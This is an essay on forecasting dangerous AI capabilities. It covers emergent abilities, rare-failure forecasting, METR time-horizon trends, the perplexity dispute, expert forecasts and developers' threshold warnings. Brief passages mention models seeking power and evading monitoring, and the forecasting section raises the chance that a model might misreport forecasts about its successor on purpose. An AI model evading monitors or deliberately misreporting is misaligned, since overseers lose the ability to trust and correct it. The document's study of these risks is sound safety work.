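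When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for nearly correct answers, most of the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Small tests can also make an ability seem to emerge suddenly. A model with a 1% success rate has a better than even chance of failing 50 attempts in a row, and its developer may then record the ability as absent.

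The jump is real for a safety team even if it appears only under some scoring methods, because an attacker needs a complete attack, and 19 correct steps out of 20 may be worth nothing. But Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that developers could see the jump coming by recording success at each step as well as overall. If a model's error rate per step on a 20-step task halves with each generation, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, its success on the whole task rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%. A developer that knew the first two step rates could have predicted the rest approximately.

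This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the answer. Models increasingly recover from their mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) lists that as one of the main reasons they can do longer tasks. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on the first try, then learns to catch and fix half its errors. Its effective accuracy rises to 95%, and its success rate on the 20-step answer triples to 36%. A developer that measured only first-try accuracy would still see 90% and miss the improvement.

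Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. A model might assign the correct option a probability of 30% and a wrong option 40%, and score zero on the question. If its successor assigns them 38% and 36%, it gets full marks, although the probabilities have changed only slightly. To forecast that result, a developer has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

Later researchers have had partial success. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computation. His forecasts of average performance on a group of difficult tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average, but his forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18. The error on individual tasks matters more to developers because they set capability thresholds for particular abilities. If a score of 50% on a hacking test called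 for stronger safeguards, a forecast of 40% would not reliably show that the model could do without them.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used smaller models to predict when an ability would suddenly appear in larger ones. They gave the smaller models extra training on examples of a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate when the ability would appear without this extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. This is a promising early-warning test, but the developer needs to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it. For a biological or cyber threat, collecting those examples may itself be dangerous.

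*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, still treats the existence of emergent abilities as an open question. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that scoring methods alone don't explain emergence. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even under smoother scoring. If the same held for dangerous abilities, a developer could watch for that value, but would first have to know it. So far, researchers have found such values by looking back at models that already had the ability.

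### Failures too rare for the tests

Sometimes a model has a dangerous behavior that appears too rarely for testers to see. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million requests, the chance of seeing this in 10,000 tests is about 0.1%. In 100 million uses after release, the developer should expect it ten times, and the chance that it never happens is less than one in 20,000.

Passing every test is therefore weak evidence that a system won't fail in use. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

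*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. For each query, it estimates the chance that the model will respond with the behavior in question, called the elicitation probability. A query that draws out dangerous instructions once in 50,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once. But a developer with access to the model can estimate the query's elicitation probability, for example by calculating how likely the model is to produce a given dangerous answer.

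Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a test, meaning the chance that the worst query produces the unwanted behavior, rises predictably as the number of queries grows. In a hypothetical example with simplified numbers, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10 million queries would produce the behavior one time in ten. The developer can then strengthen its safeguards before release, without having observed a failure.

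"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" made forecasts for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, across up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. A developer that ran 10,000 test queries and expected 100 million uses would have to forecast across a ten-thousandfold increase. To stay within the thousandfold range, it would need 100,000 test queries.

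This is the most directly useful forecasting method for a developer about to release a model, because it predicts a specific harm at a specific scale. Someone still has to name the behavior first. The method also works only if the test queries resemble what users will ask, and users change what they ask. Thousands of people may copy a working prompt from an online forum, whereas the forecast treats queries as draws from a stable population. Developers also learn little from the method about their next model, which may have different weaknesses.

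### Extending a trend line

To forecast beyond the next release, developers and outsiders mostly rely on trends over time. The best known is the trend in METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve that relates success to length. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

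*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

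At that rate, capability on this measure grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months, and by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six. Anthropic's schedule calls for a risk report every three to six months. If one report covered a model with a 27-hour horizon, the models in the next could have horizons of 48 to 86 hours. A report that was accurate when published could therefore be badly out of date before the next one appears.

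The trend can now be checked against later results. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and by November 2026 the best models had reached 27 hours. Someone who extended the seven-month doubling over those 20 months would have predicted a little over 7 hours. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, and extending that faster trend gives 32 hours. The tasks changed in between, so the comparison is rough. Still, the forecast depended almost entirely on whether the forecaster believed the recent speed-up, which in March 2025 was based on only about a year of data.

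Progress also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A trend line can't show such a change in advance and is slow to show it afterward. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a forecast using the old rate would be too low by a factor of only 1.35 after four months, which measurement error could easily hide, and by a factor of 2.4 after a year.

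Forecasters have also predicted slowdowns. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth of about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. The November 2026 doubling time still works out to tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

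That uncertainty greatly affects a developer's estimate of its lead time. Suppose its threat model includes an attack that would take a skilled hacker 80 hours. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches 80 hours in five to six months. The developer has about six weeks if the true starting horizon is 2.3 times longer, and ten months if it is 2.3 times shorter. At an 80-hour horizon, the model would still succeed at such tasks only half the time, but that may be enough for an attacker who can retry, because three independent attempts at 50% give an 88% chance of at least one success.

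The same proportional increase in human task time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the historical growth in time horizons may have been rapid because models were crossing this range.

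The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks all involved software or research, and progress elsewhere may be slower. The November update added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also does not settle whether the speed-up extends beyond programming and mathematics.

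Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how well models do real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the trend-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. The method of comparison may account for part of the gap, because Naam had to convert Epoch's index into horizons and employees may give models some impossible tasks. But it is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large, and anyone who uses METR's trend to predict how fast AI will take over ordinary office work will probably predict it too early.

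Hacking is probably closer to METR's tasks than to office work. An attacker can usually tell whether a program has crashed or a password has worked, and a model can learn from that feedback in training. So Naam's criticism is less reassuring for a security team than for, say, a management consultant. A general trend can also hide a jump in one skill, such as hacking in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

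### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began a public discussion about which trend to watch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies track pretraining loss, or equivalently perplexity, and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

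He also published OpenAI's figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast is hard to score because it doesn't specify which capabilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

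Pachocki also proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and wrote that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

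Anthropic's chief science officer, the same Jared Kaplan who helped discover the scaling laws, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures from his reply, with capability scored on an index that Anthropic calls AECI:

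| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both o1 and o3, another reasoning model, but scores below them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A safety team that watched only the loss would have seen almost no change while models learned to reason. Loss therefore cannot serve as the only warning signal, though a sudden drop would still be a good reason to run more tests.

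Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its score without changing the model's abilities much, for example by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Even honest companies would struggle to compare scores. Mowshowitz points out that models divide text into tokens differently, which affects their average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.0, and the one that splits it into 80 has an average of 1.25. Companies can avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

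The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall. If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly, since companies facing a cap would put far more effort into everything the cap did not restrict.

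Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the harms that a safety team worries about, but they are harder to measure and have no scaling law comparable to the one for loss, so a developer is less able to forecast them.

He also argued that the recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms rather than more computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, by his figure, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

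A scaling law holds for one training recipe, so algorithmic progress shifts the whole curve. If a new recipe is four times as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations gives the result that used to take 2 × 10^26. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such shifts by training small models with the public recipes and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

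A developer that changes its training recipe can retrain its small models and fit a new scaling curve before committing to the large run. A government or rival that knows only how many chips the developer has can't do this, and will tend to underestimate the next model if the recipe has improved.

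## Expert forecasts and developers' advance warnings, checked against events

Forecasters can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as that the next model will be several times larger than the last, which an engineer may know, or which laboratory step most beginners fail at, which a virologist may know. In the cases researchers have checked, forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on tests. But in one careful trial, they greatly overestimated how much the models would help people in a laboratory. AI developers' public warnings about their own models have a better record, though the developers worded them vaguely and decided for themselves when the warnings had come true.

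### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If a company finishes 65% of its projects on time, someone who gives every project a 65% chance of finishing on time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which projects are likely to be late.

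The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling such cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that an AI model will take over a fully updated web browser before July 2027 scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on that forecast if it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

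A forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes the chance is 30% and reports that, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 10% to avoid sounding alarmist, her expected score rises to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

The Brier score is much less useful for forecasts of catastrophes. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who puts it at 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who calls it impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. Nobody could distinguish the two forecasters using a realistic number of forecasts, although a safety team would want to treat their advice very differently.

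The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known work on what makes forecasters accurate. From 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. An hour or so of training improved accuracy by about 10%. It taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. Forecasters also did better when they argued over their reasons in teams and when they revised their forecasts often. The project put its best 2% together and called them superforecasters. It also averaged many people's forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. Because each person had only part of the relevant information, it then moved the average further from 50%.

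*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarizes this research as showing that crowds often beat experts, superforecasters consistently beat crowds, and specialists are often poor forecasters in their own fields. But most of Tetlock's questions were about politics and economics over the next year or so, where past elections or wars provide a base rate. A developer trying to predict whether its next model will have an entirely new ability has few past cases on which to base an estimate.

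### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out one unit of money, often play money, if an event happens. A price of 0.30 implies a 30% chance. An employee who thinks the chance is 50% can buy at that price and expect to gain 0.20 per share. Her purchase pushes the price up, so her knowledge reaches management without her having to bring anyone bad news.

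In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. Google let all its employees trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford asked staff with relevant expertise to predict weekly sales and the popularity of possible new features. Koch picked 58 people to trade on commodity prices, the economy and politics.

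Ford provides the best comparison because it already employed experts to forecast sales. Over six car models and 13 weeks, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 13% smaller. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Koch also beat their experts, but those experts had only helped to set up the questions and may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

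The markets offered very small rewards. Google's prizes were $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, Ford gave away a few $100 gift cards, and Koch only publicized the names of its best traders. Even so, 57 of the 58 people at Koch took part, and they averaged 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford.

Google's traders were too optimistic at first. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Experienced traders bet against this optimism, and it had disappeared by the end of the period that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. The two researchers also found excessive optimism in Ford's markets on new features, though the abstract of the version they published in 2015 mentions it only at Google.

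At least once, a prediction market at Google helped change a decision. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and the market odds of a hire were very low. Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the job that quarter.

The markets were accurate, but according to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, pointed out that the companies had discontinued them. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google later tried again and had started a new internal market by the end of 2021.

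An AI developer could use such a market to ask whether its next model will pass a certain hacking test, or whether a new monitoring system will be ready before release. Questions about readiness are much like Google's questions about deadlines, so the evidence carries over fairly well. Questions about a model's abilities raise a secrecy problem. Google left some goals out of its market because it couldn't show them to every employee, and a model's dangerous abilities are even more sensitive. A small, hand-picked group might get around this, since Koch's traded actively and its prices were well calibrated from the start. The group would have to include people from outside the team that built the model, or nobody would bet against the team's optimism.

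### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict progress in AI, energy, weapons and other fields. By 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

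| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have given.

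These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because anyone who expected in 2022 that language models would improve slowly would have made all four. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so the misses don't simply reflect pessimism about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

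Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A developer should therefore start from the trend and ask its experts for reasons to depart from it.

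The institute also found that the more accurate forecasters did not have different views from the others about the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. Developers can use a good record of forecasting one year's test scores to decide whom to believe about the next year's scores, but so far not about catastrophes.

In broader surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review does not establish whether the researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of predicting that such AI was 15 to 25 years away.

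The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly to find out who learns from events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. A proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

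The panel's 60% forecast looks respectable on the Brier score, at 0.16, but the date was much more surprising than that score suggests. If the yearly chance is constant, 60% over 15 years works out to only about 6% a year, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put the first year's chance lower still. A developer that had relied on the panel would have correctly expected the event but overestimated how long it had to prepare.

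The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their answers came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A median can hide a minority who expect a change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a set of very hard programming problems, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. A safety team should ask the people with the highest forecasts for their reasons, because preparing for what they predict may be much easier than dealing with it unprepared.

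### Biology: better at tests, less help in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, bears more directly on developers' thresholds. It summarizes the views of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at working out why laboratory experiments had gone wrong.

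Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The forecast was therefore at least five years too late, on an ability the experts considered dangerous.

In a later study, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices. It gave all of them internet access and some of them AI models as well, including some models without their biological safeguards. The novices attempted three core laboratory tasks related to making a virus, such as growing human cells. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

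| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 people with it. These are too few successes to rule out that AI helped somewhat. But the median forecast of 27% is very hard to defend, because a 95% confidence interval around four out of 77 reaches only about 13%.

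The virologists did worst. They may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, but this is a guess, and the groups were small enough for chance to explain much of the difference. But on the 2022 questions about AI tests, the experts did better than the superforecasters, so a developer would be unwise to rely on only one of the two groups.

The two studies are compatible, because a model may be better than a virologist at explaining why an experiment failed and still not enable a beginner to keep cells alive. But the results cast doubt on the estimate that risk rises fivefold when a model passes the troubleshooting test, because the experts who made that estimate may also have overestimated how much a model that scores well helps someone in a laboratory. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused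 outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Developers therefore need to forecast both when a model will pass each threshold's test and how much a model that passes would help a real attacker. The evidence so far suggests they should predict earlier passes and less help to attackers. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a developer in late 2026 would need to repeat it before being much reassured by the result. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could easily be too low if the forecasters overreacted to one disappointing trial.

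### AI as a forecaster

Until recently, AI models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of quarterly contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which professional forecasters led the AI systems by 11.3 and 8.9 points per question in the last two quarters of 2024, and by 17.7 and 20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. The same analysis still put the professionals ahead of individual AI systems, but teams of AI systems have since nearly matched them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

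These were live contests, in which nobody knew the answers in advance. Many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were based on questions about past events, and information about the answers can leak into a model's training data or its web searches. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes such claims and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites some evidence for it, an experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23%.

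The main benefit of AI forecasters for an AI developer is the number of questions they can answer. A team of experts might answer 50 questions a quarter, whereas an AI system can answer thousands every night, including hundreds of variants of one question about the next model. The developer can then ask its experts about the forecasts that have moved sharply. It can also run AI forecasters on confidential test results without showing those results to the whole company.

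Nobody has published a good test of how well AI systems forecast the dangerous capabilities of a developer's own models. Forecasting contests mostly cover public events with plenty of news coverage. An AI system may also share the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from, who underestimated AI. A developer that asks its current model about the dangers of the next one should also consider that the model could be wrong on purpose, and check its forecasts against those of people and other companies' models.

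### Developers' own warnings

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to study whether the release would speed up the race among AI companies. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model less would reduce the effect, according to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, so although the forecasts could inform its decision, nobody can check whether they were accurate.

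Google DeepMind obtained forecasts that outsiders can check more easily. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested models for skills such as hacking and deception, and commissioned professional forecasters to predict when future models would succeed at the same kinds of tests. A forecast about a named test can be clearly judged right or wrong, provided the developer keeps running the test in the same way.

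Developers don't always keep the same tests from one model to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. OpenAI reran two older models on the new set so that it could still compare them with newer ones. Otherwise, a forecaster would have seen scores fall suddenly and might have mistaken this for a drop in ability.

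The most important warnings for safety frameworks are a developer's statements that it expects to reach one of its own thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the company's stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons. Anthropic activated those safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) describes them as precautions against the model's potential to help spread biological and nuclear threats.

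OpenAI warned twice about its models' biological capabilities. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published a day after Anthropic's warning, said several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected them to reach that point "in the near future". In June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that upcoming models would reach High, the first of the company's two main thresholds. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July, as High in biology.

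OpenAI issued its cyber warning in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), after its models' hacking scores had risen steeply. It announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability.

| Threshold | Warning | Declared reached | Lead time | What the developer prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons | February 24, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | 87 days | Filters to block dangerous answers; tighter security against theft of the model |
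| OpenAI, High in biology (first warning) | February 25, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 142 days | More investment in safeguards; harder tests |
| OpenAI, High in biology (second warning) | June 18, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 29 days | Training to refuse requests; constant monitoring; human review; attacks by expert red teams |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | December 10, 2025 | February 2026 | About two months | Training to refuse requests; monitoring; red teams; plans for vetted access and an advisory council |

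The June warning showed little foresight, since ChatGPT agent came out 29 days later and OpenAI was probably already testing it. The warning mainly prepared the public for an announcement. The February warning was more impressive because it came almost five months before the release, and OpenAI used the time to prepare. By June, it was running early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, which it still rated below High, and had used that experience to improve its automated systems and human review.

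OpenAI had more left to do when it issued its cyber warning. It was already training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring for attacks, but it described the access program for vetted defenders and the advisory council as plans. The first High model arrived only about two months later.

OpenAI would have struggled to give this warning much earlier from its test results alone. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model could break into a simulated online retailer without being given part of the solution. About seven months later, OpenAI had a model it treated as High.

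### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so a forecast based on the trend would have predicted a model this strong around November.

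An error of seven months is longer than any of the lead times in the table. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the trend, allowing even the 142 days that OpenAI had in biology, would not yet have started work when the model arrived.

The jump was clearest in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI was less sure of a jump in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing gave defenders up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked its code with other AI tools.

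Informed people expected dangerous hacking ability in 2026, but apparently not this much of it by April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute in Washington, points to a notable jump in February with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. OpenAI had also warned in December that misuse might become possible with any company's leading models.

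Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos didn't break the trend, given the time that had passed and the model's greater size. If he is right, Mythos surprised mostly outsiders. Anthropic knew the model's size long before anyone could test it, and could have adjusted its forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also about three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, which suggests that part of the jump came from faster progress in general rather than from anything specific to Anthropic.

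The tests made the jump hard to see. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the older tests, so they looked about equally good until researchers compared them on newer, harder ones. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. To notice the next jump, a developer needs to build tests in advance that its current models still mostly fail.

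### Whether the warnings really came true

Every warning in the table preceded a declaration that the developer had reached the threshold, but developers choose which forecasts to publish, so the table may overstate their accuracy. A company might expect a new danger in ten areas, announce the three it is surest of, and never mention the rest. Outsiders would then see no false alarms and have trouble counting misses. Developers also do not always give long notice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

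The warnings were also too vague to score. "In the near future" gives no date, and "substantial probability" could mean 40% or 90%. A forecast of 40% would have given Anthropic a Brier score of 0.36, worse than always answering 50%, while a forecast of 90% would have given it 0.01. A company that keeps warning that a threshold is close while its models keep improving will almost certainly be right eventually.

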